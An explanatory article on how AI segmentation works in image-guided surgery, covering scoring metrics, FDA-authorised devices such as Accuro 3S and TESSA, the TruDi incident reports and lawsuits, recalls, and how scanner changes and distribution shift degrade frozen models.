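# Data integrity and model drift in AI-enhanced medical imaging devices

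## How AI locates anatomy during an operation

In image-guided surgery, a computer shows the position of an instrument on a scan of the patient, so that the surgeon can aim at structures beneath the surface or avoid them. Newer systems also use artificial intelligence. A neural network, trained on scans in which people or other software have labelled the anatomy, marks the organs, vessels, nerves, bones or tumours in a new scan, and the surgeon works from both the marks and the scan.

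The coloured outlines that the software draws on a scan depend on the data that reach the network. Data integrity means that data are complete, correctly described and unaltered since acquisition. Model drift is a change in a model's performance over time, usually because its inputs have changed while the model has not. The software can process a scan with a damaged file header, or one from a scanner not represented in the training data, and still draw outlines that look as tidy as usual.

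### From the scanner to the screen

During an operation to place screws in the lumbar spine, a cone-beam CT (CBCT) scanner may rotate an X-ray source and a flat detector around the patient to record a series of X-ray images, called projections, from different angles. Software reconstructs these into a volume, a three-dimensional grid of small boxes called voxels, each holding a number for how strongly the tissue at that point weakens X-rays. If the patient breathes during the scan or a metal implant disturbs the beam, the volume will contain blur or streaks that carry through to every later step.

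The scanner then sends the volume to the navigation computer, and usually to the hospital's image archive, in DICOM, the standard format and protocol for medical images. A DICOM file's header records the patient's identity and the scan's orientation and scale. Software needs the header as much as the image, because the voxel values alone do not show which side is left or how many millimetres apart the voxels are.

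The next step is segmentation, which assigns each voxel to an anatomical structure. The voxels assigned to a structure form its mask. *IMPACT-Seg* (Hémon, Boussot et al., 2026) describes a network that segments 126 structures on CT, CBCT and MRI. It was built for radiotherapy, but the same steps would work in an operating room. The software resamples the volume to voxels of 1.5 × 1.5 × 2.0 mm, rescales the brightness values to a common average and spread, and cuts the volume into overlapping cubes 128 voxels on a side. For each voxel in a cube, the network outputs a probability for every structure and for background. Where cubes overlap, the software keeps the label from the more confident one, then maps the labels back onto the original grid. The three-dimensional version took 2.3 seconds to process a CBCT on a workstation graphics card, which is fast enough for a surgeon to wait for. At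 this coarse resolution, the network could not reliably learn the optic nerves, the optic chiasm (where those nerves cross) or the cochleae, so Hémon and colleagues suppressed those outputs.

At this point the software has a labelled scan that is not yet aligned with the patient. Registration computes the transformation that aligns one image with another, or with the patient's body. Tracking measures the instrument's position with cameras or a magnetic field, normally relative to a marker fixed to the patient. The navigation software combines the two to calculate where the instrument's tip is in the scan, then displays the tip and masks together. The display is accurate only while the marker does not move on the bone and the anatomy keeps the shape it had in the scan.

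### What each kind of scan shows

CT shows bone sharply and, with contrast dye in the blood, vessels too. Its voxel values follow a physical scale, so a given tissue has roughly the same value on different scanners, which makes it easier for a network to recognise. CBCT uses the same physics in a machine that fits around an operating table. Its wide beam lets in more scattered radiation, and Hémon and colleagues list noise, motion artefacts and truncation (parts of the body falling outside the field of view) among its other faults. Expert-labelled CBCTs are also scarce, so the group simulated 2,864 from already labelled CTs, adding the faults of real machines.

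MRI separates soft tissues that look alike on CT, such as tumour and healthy brain, or ligament and muscle. Its brightness values have no fixed scale and change with the scanner settings. Few operating rooms have an MRI scanner, so the MRI used for surgical navigation is often taken before the operation. Neosoma Brain Mets, an authorised diagnostic product, uses AI to outline brain metastases on MRI scans taken after an injection of contrast agent.

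Ultrasound gives a live picture from a hand-held probe, without radiation. It shows boundaries between tissues as echoes, and bone reflects so much sound that whatever lies behind it is in shadow. The picture also changes with every tilt of the probe. A network for ultrasound therefore has to segment frames as they arrive, whereas a network for CT works on one finished volume. For example, GE's Venue ultrasound machine has a feature that segments the anatomy around the nerves an anaesthetist wants to numb.

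### Scoring a detection

The usual score for a mask is the Dice score, which measures its overlap with a reference mask, most often one that an expert drew. It is twice the number of voxels the two masks share, divided by the sum of their sizes:

Dice = 2 × |A ∩ B| / (|A| + |B|)

Suppose an expert marks 120 voxels as a vessel, the software marks 100, and 90 voxels are in both masks. The Dice score is 2 × 90 / (120 + 100), or about 0.82. A score of 1 means identical masks and 0 means no overlap. The score does not measure how many millimetres apart the two surfaces are. A thin rim of error all the way round the vessel and a missing stretch at the end can both score 0.82, although the difference would matter to a surgeon. Researchers therefore often add a distance measure, commonly the 95th-percentile Hausdorff distance. 95% of the points on one surface lie within this distance of the other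 surface.

Averages across many structures also leave out a lot of detail. Hémon and colleagues report that the three-dimensional network achieved a mean Dice of 0.863 on CT, 0.824 on CBCT and 0.704 on MRI in their internal tests of all 126 structures. People produced much of the reference labelling by reviewing and correcting other models' predictions, so these scores partly measure agreement with older software.

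Other scores suit yes-or-no questions, such as whether a tumour is present or whether a mask is wrong. Sensitivity is the share of true cases that a test finds. Specificity is the share of cases without the condition that the test correctly leaves unflagged. Many tests output a number, and someone has to choose the threshold above which it counts as a yes. Two further scores cover all thresholds. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen true case gets a higher number than a randomly chosen false one, and guessing gives 0.5. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises what share of a test's alarms are correct as it finds more of the true cases. Guessing gives an AUPRC equal to the share of cases that are true, which is low when faults are rare. In one CT test by Hémon and colleagues, 10.5% of the structures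 had a Dice score below 0.7, which they counted as failure, so an alarm that guessed at random would have had an AUPRC of about 0.105 and an AUROC of 0.5.

### Two authorised devices

The Accuro 3S, from Rivanna Medical, is a portable ultrasound machine that helps anaesthetists place a needle or catheter near the spinal cord for procedures such as epidurals. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) cleared it in May 2025 through the 510(k) route, in which a manufacturer shows that a device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Innolitics, a consultancy that republishes FDA records, has the clearance letter and Rivanna's summary on its *Accuro 3S* page. The probe holds two arrays of 64 elements side by side, and the machine merges their images into one. Rivanna says the narrow gap between the arrays lets the needle pass through the middle of the probe, according to AuntMinnie's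 trade report *Rivanna gets FDA nod for ultrasound system*.

SpineNav-AI, the AI component of Rivanna's Accuro, works on live images. A convolutional neural network segments structures of the lumbar spine and displays them as graphics, and the software uses those segmentations to indicate where the epidural region lies and how deep it is. An earlier Accuro did this by matching the image against templates. According to Rivanna's summary, the anaesthetist uses the tool before inserting the needle, scanning the back to plan the needle's path.

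Rivanna tested the software on 10,080 frames from 81 people at seven sites, against labels from a panel of three radiologists. For each structure, the company required 70% accuracy per frame and detection in 80% of the sequences, thresholds it took from a survey of intended users. In the results Innolitics reproduces, accuracy per frame was 82.1% to 99.3% and detection per sequence was 91.7% to 100%, depending on the structure, with Dice scores between 0.64 and 0.87. The epidural indicator was off by an average of 1.61 (± 2.57) mm sideways and 2.42 (± 3.41) mm in depth. If the figures after the ± are standard deviations, as is usual, they exceed the averages, so a minority of frames must have been off by much more than two or three millimetres. FDA required no clinical study, so the tests show how closely the software matches radiologists on recorded frames, but not whether it helps anaesthetists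 place needles better.

Smith+Nephew's TESSA, by contrast, combines live video with a scan taken before surgery. It guides reconstruction of the anterior cruciate ligament in the knee, where the surgeon drills a tunnel into the thigh bone to anchor the new ligament. According to Smith+Nephew (2026), deep-learning software on Amazon's cloud servers builds a three-dimensional model of the patient's bone from the MRI or CT scan. During the operation, the system overlays that model on video from the arthroscope, the thin camera inside the joint. The overlay therefore shows the bone as it was when the scan was taken.

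In July 2026 FDA (2026) granted TESSA a De Novo classification, the route for low- or moderate-risk devices with no equivalent on the market. The order describes a rigid frame of reference, a calibrated guide and fiducial markers, which are small trackable targets that the surgeon temporarily fixes inside the joint. FDA limits the device to first-time reconstructions in adults, to placement of the tunnel in the thigh bone, and to cases where the surgeon can refer to rigid bony structures. The last condition is sensible because a thigh bone keeps its shape between the scan and the operation, while a liver or brain may not.

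FDA requires manufacturers of this class of device to run simulated operations, for instance on cadavers, to measure the accuracy of the whole system and check that the markers hold. They must also test image delay and list on the label any conditions that could reduce accuracy. The order does not mention AI, CT or MRI. It requires general software validation, which may well cover the bone model, but no separate accuracy test of the network that builds it. A whole-system test catches a bad bone model if one occurs in the test cases, but it gives little idea of how often this will happen in patients. Smith+Nephew supports its claim of greater accuracy with an internal report that compares TESSA with published results for standard techniques.

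### Four different errors

**A missed structure** is anatomy that the network leaves unmarked, and on the screen it looks the same as a structure that isn't there. Overlap scores alone can hide these misses. In a study of 70 patients, the Neosoma Brain Mets software reached a sensitivity of 0.90 and a Dice score of 0.86, according to Innolitics' *Neosoma Brain Mets* page. A surgeon who read only the Dice score, which measures how well the outlines fitted, could easily overlook that about a tenth of the metastases had no outline. The software also marked 0.57 false lesions per scan. Even a network with broad training sometimes leaves out whole organs or bones. On CT and MRI scans from outside their training collection, Hémon and colleagues counted 88 structures for which the three-dimensional network predicted no voxels.

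The software can find a structure but draw its edge in the wrong place. Hémon's group tested their network on 80 CBCTs of patients receiving radiotherapy for pancreatic cancer. For the stomach and small bowel combined, the Dice score was 0.735 and the 95th-percentile distance was 9.5 mm. With an error of that size, a path that looks safe could pass through the bowel wall. Some of the error reflects real doubt about where the edge is, since two experts who independently outlined ten of the scans had a Dice score of only 0.847 with each other. The network scored 0.795 against the experts on those ten.

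A segmentation mask can follow a bone exactly but carry the label of the neighbouring bone. Vertebrae are the standard example, because adjacent ones look much alike and software can tell them apart reliably only by counting from a landmark. On 58 CT scans from the VISCERAL collection, Hémon and colleagues first scored the outline alone by merging all the vertebrae into one structure, then checked the labels.

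| Model, VISCERAL CT | Dice, all vertebrae merged | Correct level |
|---|---|---|
| IMPACT-Seg, 2.5D | 0.913 | 93% |
| IMPACT-Seg, 3D | 0.917 | 97% |
| TotalSegmentator | 0.929 | 98% |

The two IMPACT-Seg networks outline the spine almost equally well, but the 2.5D network gets the vertebral level wrong more than twice as often, probably because its input covers less of the spine. It processes five adjacent slices, which span about a centimetre of height, less than one lumbar vertebra. The 3D network processes cubes that span roughly 25 cm. Both networks did worse on CT scans from a separate collection, with 87% and 92% of levels correct.

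Scoring all the vertebrae as one merged structure hides errors in naming them. If the software outlines every vertebra perfectly but shifts each name by one level, the merged Dice score is 1 and the score for each named vertebra is 0. Something close to this happened on the worst-scoring real chest CBCT in the set, where both networks outlined the ribs and vertebrae but labelled them one level off. Hémon and colleagues suggest adding a processing step that enforces the order of the spine. This should catch a skipped or repeated vertebra, but would not by itself catch a whole run of vertebrae shifted by one level, because they are still in order, and a surgeon relying on those labels to find a single disc would be directed to the wrong one.

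The software can outline and name a structure correctly but display the overlay several millimetres from the real anatomy. The marker may have slipped, the registration may have been poor, or the organ may have moved since the scan. Lawsuits over TruDi, a navigation system for sinus surgery, allege that surgeons were misled about where their instruments were. A Dice score against an expert's outline can't reveal this error, because the expert and the software both outline the structure on the same scan, without reference to the patient's position on the table.

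Soft organs make the problem worse. Hémon and colleagues simulated breathing by moving the lungs, heart and upper abdominal organs up to about 11 mm. Their method for aligning chest CTs with CBCTs ranked first in a public competition with a Dice overlap score of 0.762, but matching landmarks in the two aligned images still lay 13.2 mm apart on average. A breathing chest is a harder case than a screw in a lumbar vertebra, but the result shows that large organs can overlap well even when there is a large error at the particular point a surgeon is aiming for.

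### Why the weights stay fixed

A network's weights are the numbers, set during training, that determine its output for a given image. In most authorised devices, the manufacturer freezes these weights before release, so the network does not learn from the operations it is used in.

Part of the reason is that test results apply only to the set of weights that was tested. Rivanna's figures for the Accuro 3S are for the network tested on those 81 people. If the software retrained itself after each procedure, the figures would soon apply to a version that no hospital was running. FDA's clearance letter for the device refers Rivanna to guidance on which software changes need a new submission. The manufacturer must still review, approve and document changes too small to need one. FDA reminded Rivanna of this in April 2026, in the letter about a later machine on Innolitics' *Accuro XV (K254021)*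 page. A manufacturer can also ask FDA to authorise a predetermined change control plan (PCCP), which sets out future changes to the model in advance.

To learn from an operation, the network would also need correct outlines of the anatomy, and nobody in an operating room has time to draw them by hand. A network that trained on its own unchecked output could reinforce its mistakes.

Freezing a model's weights ensures that every hospital with the same version runs the same model, and it lets engineers reproduce a fault by feeding in the same image. But hospitals replace scanners, vendors update reconstruction software, and a device tested on one group of patients is later used on others. Each change can cause a distribution shift, a difference between the data a model learned from and the data it now receives, and frozen weights cannot adjust to it.

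## Incident reports, recalls and lawsuits

Injuries to surgical patients from distribution shifts or damaged data would probably first appear in incident reports, recalls and lawsuits. The United States has all three for AI-enhanced devices. They contain serious allegations, including strokes after sinus surgery, but nobody has publicly shown that AI caused the injuries described below, or traced them to drift, corruption or tampering.

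### TruDi before and after AI

TruDi shows ear, nose and throat surgeons where their instruments are on a scan of the patient's head. An error of a few millimetres matters because the sinuses lie just below the brain, and the carotid arteries, which supply the brain, run past the sphenoid sinus behind very thin bone.

In 2021 Acclarent, then a unit of Johnson & Johnson, announced that it had added machine learning to TruDi, a device it had sold for about three years. According to Reuters' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury before the change, and has received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events since. The reports describe injuries to at least 10 people between late 2021 and November 2025. Most allegedly involved TruDi showing a surgeon the wrong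 position for an instrument inside the patient's head. One patient reportedly leaked cerebrospinal fluid from the nose, and in another case a surgeon reportedly punctured the base of the skull. Two patients allegedly had strokes after damage to a major artery.

Acclarent announced the new features on Twitter in October 2021. On LinkedIn, the company described software that uses machine learning to identify parts of the patient's anatomy and calculate the shortest valid path between two points the surgeon chooses, which it calls TruPath. In July 2023 FDA cleared TruDi V3, which added manual editing of the segmentation and a three-dimensional display of the path to the target. The manufacturer's summary for V3 compares it with V2, submitted in 2019, and does not mention AI in either version. Acclarent announced its AI in 2021, between the two submissions. FDA may have reviewed the AI separately,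 or the manufacturer may have judged that the change did not need a new submission.

### The two Texas lawsuits

Erin Ralph had a sinuplasty at a hospital in Fort Worth. In this operation, a surgeon inflates a small balloon to widen a sinus opening. The AI Incident Database's *Erin Ralph* page dates the operation to 23 June 2022. Her lawsuit alleges that TruDi "misled and misdirected" her surgeon, Marc Dean, and that an injury to a carotid artery led to a blood clot. She had a stroke, and according to a fundraising appeal, her surgeons removed part of her skull to give her brain room to swell.

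Dean performed the same procedure on Donna Fernihough in May 2023, also using TruDi. She alleges in her suit that a carotid artery "blew" during the operation and that she had a stroke the same day. She also alleges that Acclarent's president wanted AI "as a marketing tool", that Dean warned of unresolved problems, and that the company set a goal of "only 80% accuracy" for some of the new technology. Reuters could not establish whether Dean gave that warning. Acclarent paid Dean more than $550,000 in consulting fees between 2014 and 2024. He did not comment, and his attorney cited patient privacy and the litigation.

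The 80% figure is hard to judge without knowing what it measured. A Dice score of 0.8 for a small structure would be unremarkable, but it would be alarming if one path in five crossed an artery. Rivanna set a lower threshold for its Accuro 3S, 70% accuracy per frame, and FDA cleared that device.

Acclarent denies the allegations in both suits and says that it only distributed TruDi and did not design or manufacture it. The V3 summary does name another company, Biosense Webster, as the applicant. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, told Reuters that there is "no credible evidence" of a causal connection between TruDi, its AI and the alleged injuries. It says the reports show only that a TruDi system was in use when something went wrong. Both suits were ongoing in February 2026, Ralph's in Dallas County District Court and Fernihough's in the federal court in Fort Worth.

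Before suing, Ralph asked a court to let her lawyers question an Acclarent representative under oath and obtain company documents. The trial judge agreed. Texas law allows no appeal against such an order, so Acclarent asked a higher court for mandamus, a direct command to the judge to withdraw it. In June 2024 the higher court held that Ralph had not shown why she needed this before filing a suit, and ordered the trial court to deny her request (Walker, 2024, *In Re Acclarent, Inc. v. the State of Texas*). The ruling was procedural and did not address whether TruDi had worked properly.

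The opinion shows that neither side had established much by then. Ralph's petition listed three possible causes: negligence by the surgeon, negligence by the doctor monitoring her nerves during the operation, or a defect in the device, particularly in its AI. Her lawyer told the court that the monitoring equipment had apparently worked, and that surgeons and hospitals had complained of instruments ending up in the wrong part of the sinus. He also mentioned a voluntary recall that came with little explanation. He said the AI was added a couple of years before the operation, although Acclarent's October 2021 post came only eight months before it. The court made no findings on his arguments.

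Acclarent offered to state in an affidavit who supplied the AI and whether FDA had approved its inclusion. Ralph's lawyer insisted on a deposition, which counted against him. Yeary (2024), writing on a drug and device law blog, welcomed the decision and argued that plaintiffs should commit to a lawsuit before they see a company's internal records. That protects manufacturers from speculative searches, but an injured patient may have to allege a software defect before learning which software was running.

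### Instrument position and segmentation

The plaintiffs tend to treat TruDi as a single system that gave the surgeon wrong information. The summary FDA published with the V3 clearance lets readers consider the instrument's position separately from the segmentation of the anatomy.

TruDi locates the instrument using a pad that generates a magnetic field. The field induces a current in a sensor at the instrument's tip, and the system uses that signal to calculate the tip's position ten times a second. A tracker on the patient's forehead compensates for head movement. The surgeon uses a probe to register the patient's face to the CT scan. A fault in any of these steps makes the system display the tip in the wrong place. Even when the system displays the tip correctly, a segmentation error can send the planned path through a structure the surgeon should avoid.

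The manufacturer's accuracy tests covered only the instrument's position. When engineers compared TruDi's readings with those of a highly accurate robot, the error was 0.55 mm, with a standard deviation of 0.2 mm. In a simulated procedure that included CT registration and navigation, it was 1.2 mm (± 0.2), against 1.1 mm for V2. The specification is 2 mm RMS. RMS, or root mean square, is the square root of the average squared error:

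RMS = √((e₁² + e₂² + … + eₙ²) / n)

RMS gives large errors more weight than a plain average does, but the limit still allows some of them. Three perfect readings and one that is 4 mm off have an RMS of exactly 2 mm. If the standard deviation describes individual readings, V3's simulated result is about 1.2 mm RMS, which is well within the specification. A simulation may not reproduce problems that occur in real operations, such as a tracker shifting on the skin or metal distorting the magnetic field. FDA cleared V3 without any clinical data.

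The summary gives no Dice score or other measure of how accurately the software outlines anatomy or plans a path, so readers cannot use it to estimate how often TruPath would suggest a dangerous route.

Most of the injury reports allege a wrong instrument position, which suggests a problem with tracking or registration. V3 uses the same magnetic technology as V2, which was submitted two years before Acclarent announced the AI. This is evidence against AI as the cause, but it doesn't rule it out. A surgeon who followed a badly planned path might well report that the system had misdirected them, and an update that adds AI can also introduce bugs elsewhere in the software.

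### Why report counts are not rates

Reports about TruDi rose from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four, or from fewer than three a year to roughly 25, about nine times as many. These figures don't show whether TruDi became more dangerous, because the number of operations is unknown. The rate of reports per operation would have stayed the same if surgeons used TruDi nine times as often after 2021, and would have risen ninefold if use stayed flat.

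The number of reports also depends on who files them. Manufacturers must tell FDA about deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that could cause either if they happened again. Hospitals must report deaths and serious injuries, while doctors and patients can report voluntarily. Publicity about AI can prompt people to report problems they would previously have ignored. FDA cautions that reports often lack detail, that several may describe the same incident, and that reports alone cannot establish blame. Reports can also undercount problems, because people can't report a wrong outline they didn't notice.

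Not every malfunction of an AI-enhanced device involves its AI. Cables can break, for example, and V3's are more robust than V2's. Reuters found at least 1,401 reports, filed between 2021 and October 2025, about devices on FDA's list of 1,357 AI products. A report of a broken cable would count towards that total just as a report of a misplaced artery would. At least 115 of the reports, or 8%, mentioned software, algorithms or programming. The share that involved software could be higher, since a surgeon who sees an instrument in the wrong place often cannot tell whether software caused the error.

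The list is also incomplete. Reuters notes that FDA compiled it by searching regulatory documents for AI-related terms. Such a search would miss the TruDi V3 summary.

According to 16 reports, Medtronic's implantable heart monitors failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses. The monitors use deep learning but are not imaging devices. Medtronic reviewed all 16 episodes and concluded that its device had missed only one event. It attributed some of the others to problems with displaying data, and had told FDA that "user confusion" was behind some incidents. Medtronic declined to explain every incident fully, so outsiders cannot check most of its account.

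### Records that could identify the cause

An engineer investigating an operation like Ralph's would want to reconstruct what the system received, what it calculated and what the surgeon saw. The engineer would need the original scan file from the scanner and the copy that reached the navigation computer, both with their headers. Comparing the files' checksums, short codes calculated from their contents, would quickly show whether the two were identical. The engineer would also need the software version and model weights, the displayed masks and path, the registration result, and a timed record of the instrument and tracker positions. Access logs would show who had opened or changed the files.

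| Possible cause | What the records would show |
|---|---|
| Drift | Scans and software are intact, but recent scans differ from the training data and errors have become more common |
| Accidental corruption | The scan or header changed on the way, at a step where a transfer or conversion went wrong |
| Tampering | The scan, weights or software differ from a trusted copy, and access logs show an unauthorised change |
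| Ordinary model error | Scan and software are intact, the scan resembles the training data, and rerunning the model reproduces the wrong mask |
| Tracking or registration error | The mask is correct, but the recorded tip position does not match the anatomy |

An investigator can find a damaged header or a wrong registration in the records of a single operation, but would need results from many operations to tell whether the model's performance had drifted, because any model makes some mistakes even on images like those it was trained on.

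TruDi may have kept few of these records at the time of the two operations. The V3 summary lists archiving patient data as a function that V2 did not support, and FDA cleared V3 two months after Fernihough's surgery. The hospitals would normally have kept the original scans, but a scan alone does not show where the tip icon was when an artery tore. Protective orders also cover Dean's records and the material supporting Fernihough's claims, so independent engineers cannot examine any logs among them.

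### A labelling complaint about fetal ultrasound

The FDA received a complaint about Sonio Detect, software that uses machine learning to help analyse prenatal ultrasound images. The complaint alleged that the algorithm "wrongly labels fetal structures and associates them with the wrong body parts". The main text of a Reuters article dates the complaint to June 2025, but a highlighted quotation in the same article dates it to June 2022.

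This would be the same type of error as mislabeling a vertebra by one level. The complaint mentions no harm to patients. Samsung Medison, which owns Sonio Detect, replied that the report "does not indicate any safety issue" and that FDA had not asked Sonio to take any action. Neither statement establishes whether the labels were wrong. A fairly simple test would be to rerun the software on those images and have specialists check the labels, but a single complaint could not show how often the problem occurs.

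### Recalls of AI-enabled devices

A recall is firmer evidence of a fault than an unconfirmed report, because a company has decided that a product needs correcting or removing. Researchers from Johns Hopkins, Georgetown and Yale linked 60 FDA-authorised AI devices to 182 recalls in a research letter in JAMA Health Forum in August 2025. According to Reuters, 43% of the recalls came less than a year after authorisation, about twice the rate for all devices authorised under similar rules.

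The early recalls are worrying, but they should be compared with those of equally new devices. FDA's list of AI devices has doubled since 2022, so many of them are new, and a device that has been on sale for six months can only have had an early recall. AI devices will look worse than an older comparison group for that reason alone. The totals also include any recall of a device that contains AI, even if the AI was not at fault, and a recall can mean anything from a software update to withdrawal from the market.

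Early recalls also point more to faults present at release than to gradual drift. They could still reflect a distribution shift if the hospitals' scans differed from the manufacturer's test scans from the first day. Most AI-enabled devices do not have to be tested on patients before they reach the market. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that manufacturers instead cite earlier devices that had no AI, and that he doubts this approach can ensure safety.

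Current and former FDA employees told Reuters that about 15 of the 40 AI scientists in the agency's imaging and software division were laid off or left in early 2025. Their work had included checking whether a model's performance deteriorated over time. A spokesperson for the US health department said that FDA still applies the same rigorous standards to AI devices as to other products and continues to recruit.

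### ECRI's reporting network

In August 2026, *ECRI expands reporting network to AI errors* (Taylor, 2026) reported that ECRI, a US non-profit that works on patient safety, had opened its network to reports of AI-related risks from healthcare providers. This could bring in near misses that hospitals don't have to report to FDA, such as a mask on the wrong vertebra that a surgeon noticed in time. The reports would be much more useful for finding drift or corruption if hospitals attached the scan and the software version. Calculating a rate would still require the number of operations.

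## How images drift away from the training data

An engineer who suspects drift has to work out whether the change is in the images, in how often each structure appears in them, or in what counts as a correct label. The usual framework treats an image X and its correct labels Y as a draw from a joint probability distribution, P(X, Y). P(X) describes how often different images occur, P(Y) describes how common each label is, and P(Y|X) describes how likely a label is for a given image. Guan, Bates and Zhou (2025) use these terms in *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* to define three types of distribution shift.

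### Covariate, label and concept shift

In covariate shift, P(X) changes but P(Y|X) stays the same. Suppose a hospital replaces its CBCT scanner with one that produces grainier images. An expert would label the new images by the same rules as the old ones, but the network wasn't trained on images like them. Dolin, Li and colleagues (2025) point out in *Statistically Valid Post-Deployment Monitoring Should Be Standard for AI-Based Digital Health* that, without a separate test, it is usually impossible to verify that P(Y|X) is unchanged. If the new scanner blurs the border between bone and disc, the same shade of grey could be either, and P(Y|X) has changed too.

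Label shift is a change in P(Y), how common each structure is, while P(X|Y), how each structure looks, stays the same. Surgery to remove a tumour can cause label shift, since tumour may fill a fifth of an ultrasound image at the start of the operation and a fiftieth near the end. The remaining tumour may look the same, but if the network keeps marking healthy tissue as tumour at the same rate, a much larger share of its marks will be wrong.

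In concept shift, P(Y|X) changes, so the same image needs a different label. *Patient-Specific Real-Time Segmentation in Trackerless Brain Ultrasound* (2024) notes that definitions of the surgical target vary between patients and surgeons. If a brain surgery department starts removing a margin of normal-looking tissue around each tumour, the outline its surgeons need will change even though the scans stay the same.

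Differences in labelling conventions have a similar effect. In the pancreatic cancer scans that Hémon and colleagues used, experts grouped the first part of the duodenum with the stomach and the rest with the small bowel, whereas the networks label the duodenum as one organ. The three-dimensional IMPACT-Seg network had a Dice score of 0.477 for the small bowel and 0.690 for the stomach with duodenum. When these organs were merged into one region to remove the effect of the convention, it scored 0.735. Larger regions tend to score higher, so the convention explains only part of the difference.

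### Change over months and change within one operation

A hospital's images change over months as its scanners, protocols, software and patients change. Guan and colleagues associate distribution shifts with a gradual decline in performance, but images can also change abruptly. For example, a software update may change how every image looks afterwards.

Dolin and colleagues warn that averages can hide this kind of decline when it affects only some patients. Suppose a tenth of a hospital's patients have metal implants, and a new protocol lowers the Dice score from 0.85 to 0.45 for them alone. The hospital's average would fall by only 0.04, to 0.81.

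Images also change during an operation, even on the same machine with the same settings. The surgeon cuts into tissue, air and blood enter the wound, metal retractors hold it open, and the organ may move. Some of these images are what Guan and colleagues call anomalies, single inputs that lie outside the range of the training data and can cause a sudden failure. These changes start over with each patient, and monthly statistics that mix images from all stages could easily miss a problem that occurs only in the last half hour of an operation.

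A hospital can test the software on a new scanner before using it on patients. To cover changes during surgery, the manufacturer would have to collect and label images from every stage of the operation. Researchers have so far concentrated on the start of the operation. The two ultrasound studies described below used only images from before the surgeon began removing the tumour, although one drew on collections that also contain later images.

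### A fixed threshold after a scanner change

A network that looks for a single structure gives each voxel a score, and the software marks the voxel if its score exceeds a threshold. Suppose the scores of background voxels follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, written N(0,1), and those of the structure follow N(2,1). The threshold is 1, halfway between the two means. With Φ(z) for the share of a standard normal distribution that lies below z:

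Sensitivity = Φ(2 − 1) = 84%

Specificity = Φ(1 − 0) = 84%

A new scanner then lowers every score by 0.5. The distributions become N(−0.5,1) and N(1.5,1), but the threshold stays at 1:

Sensitivity = Φ(1.5 − 1) = 69%

Specificity = Φ(1 + 0.5) = 93%

The software now misses 31% of the structure's voxels instead of 16%. AUROC remains 0.92 because it depends only on how the scores rank, and subtracting the same amount from every score doesn't change the ranking. Lowering the threshold to 0.5 would restore the original performance.

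The Dice score can be even more misleading here. If the structure makes up 10% of the voxels, Dice rises from 0.51 to 0.60 after the scanner change because the software falsely marks far fewer background voxels. A manufacturer that tracked only Dice would see an improvement, even though a surgeon trying to avoid a nerve would see less of it outlined.

Label shift can do harm without changing sensitivity or specificity. With the original scanner and both measures at 84%, the share of marked voxels that are correct falls from 57% when tumour makes up a fifth of the image to 10% when it makes up a fiftieth.

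Networks that segment many structures usually give each voxel the most probable label instead of using a threshold. They can fail in a similar way when a new scanner lowers the probability of a thin vessel just enough to make "background" the most probable label. Real scanner changes rarely shift every score by the same amount, so they usually make the ranking of scores somewhat worse too.

### The 2023 acquisition-shift study

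Roschewitz, Khara and colleagues (2023), in *Automatic correction of performance drift under acquisition shift in medical image classification*, found much the same pattern in breast cancer screening. They trained a network to detect cancer on mammograms and chose the threshold at which sensitivity equalled specificity on images from a Hologic scanner. They then tested the network on three other manufacturers' scanners, with about 4,000 patients for each. AUROC stayed about as high on all three, but the balance between sensitivity and specificity shifted substantially.

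The group also reported Youden's index, which is sensitivity plus specificity minus 1. On the IMS Giotto scanner it was only 0.295, and correcting the scores raised it to 0.651. On the Siemens and GE scanners, the correction restored the balance between sensitivity and specificity but left the index almost unchanged, at about 0.59 and 0.64, because the network's gain on one measure had roughly equaled its loss on the other.

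Their correction, called unsupervised prediction alignment, needs no correct diagnoses for the new images. It collects the network's scores from the new scanner and works out what share of them lie below each value. It then replaces each score with the one at the same rank in the reference data:

s′ = F_ref⁻¹(F_new(s))

F_new(s) is the share of new scores at or below s, and F_ref⁻¹ gives the reference score with the same share of reference scores at or below it. In the worked example, the method would add 0.5 to every score. It preserves the ranking of the scores, so it cannot change AUROC.

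The correction gave good results with about 250 patients from the new scanner and was close to its best with 500. In simulations, the researchers refitted it each week for each scanner, using images from the previous two weeks. It kept sensitivity and specificity in balance while one scanner gradually replaced another, and it adapted quickly to a simulated software update that made the images sharper.

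Roschewitz and colleagues advise against using the method automatically when the cause of a shift is unknown. It works only if cancer is about as common among the new patients as in the reference data and the network still ranks images well. Both conditions would be hard to meet in an operating room. If software applied the method to ultrasound images taken after the surgeon had removed a tumour, it would stretch the scores to match images that still contained one, and would mark healthy tissue as tumour. Collecting enough cases would also be difficult. A screening centre can often collect 500 in days, but a hospital with five navigated operations a week would need almost two years.

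This result fits a wider pattern described in later work. Guan and colleagues describe a study in which seven models for predicting acute kidney injury continued to rank patients well over nine years, but their predicted risks became less accurate. Dolin and colleagues propose formal statistical tests for shifts, which belong with the monitoring of many operations. Hémon's group tried to prevent the problem by training on more varied images and measured how well this worked for CBCT.

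### Cone-beam CT

Scatter, noise and truncation make cone-beam CT (CBCT) scans look different from the CT scans used to train most segmentation networks. Scatter occurs when tissue deflects some X-rays so that they hit the detector in the wrong place. The detector then registers more radiation than came straight through, so the reconstruction underestimates the density of the tissue and parts of the image look too dark. Noise looks like grain and comes from random variation in the number of X-rays reaching the detector. Truncation occurs when part of the body lies outside the field of view. That part still weakens the beam in some projections, and the reconstruction puts the effect in the wrong place, often as a bright band near the edge.

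Metal is a particular problem in surgery. A screw or retractor absorbs most of the X-rays that hit it, which leaves little information about anything in line with it, and streaks spread out from the metal in the image. Both effects make it harder to see the bone around a new screw, which is often what the surgeon wants to check.

Measuring how much these faults affect segmentation is hard because a patient's anatomy changes between a CT and a later CBCT. Hémon and colleagues avoided this problem by using their simulated CBCTs. They made three from each of 955 CT scans, choosing at random from five scanner profiles and adding faults of varying severity, including scatter, noise, truncation, breathing motion and metal streaks. They reconstructed each simulated CBCT on the original CT's voxel grid, so both scans showed the same anatomy in the same position and the original labels still applied.

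On 497 such pairs, the Dice scores of three existing models were between 0.153 and 0.178 lower on simulated CBCT than on CT. The score of IMPACT-Seg's three-dimensional network, which was trained on CBCT, CT and MRI, was 0.022 lower. Detector blur and breathing motion were associated with the largest drops in the existing models' scores.

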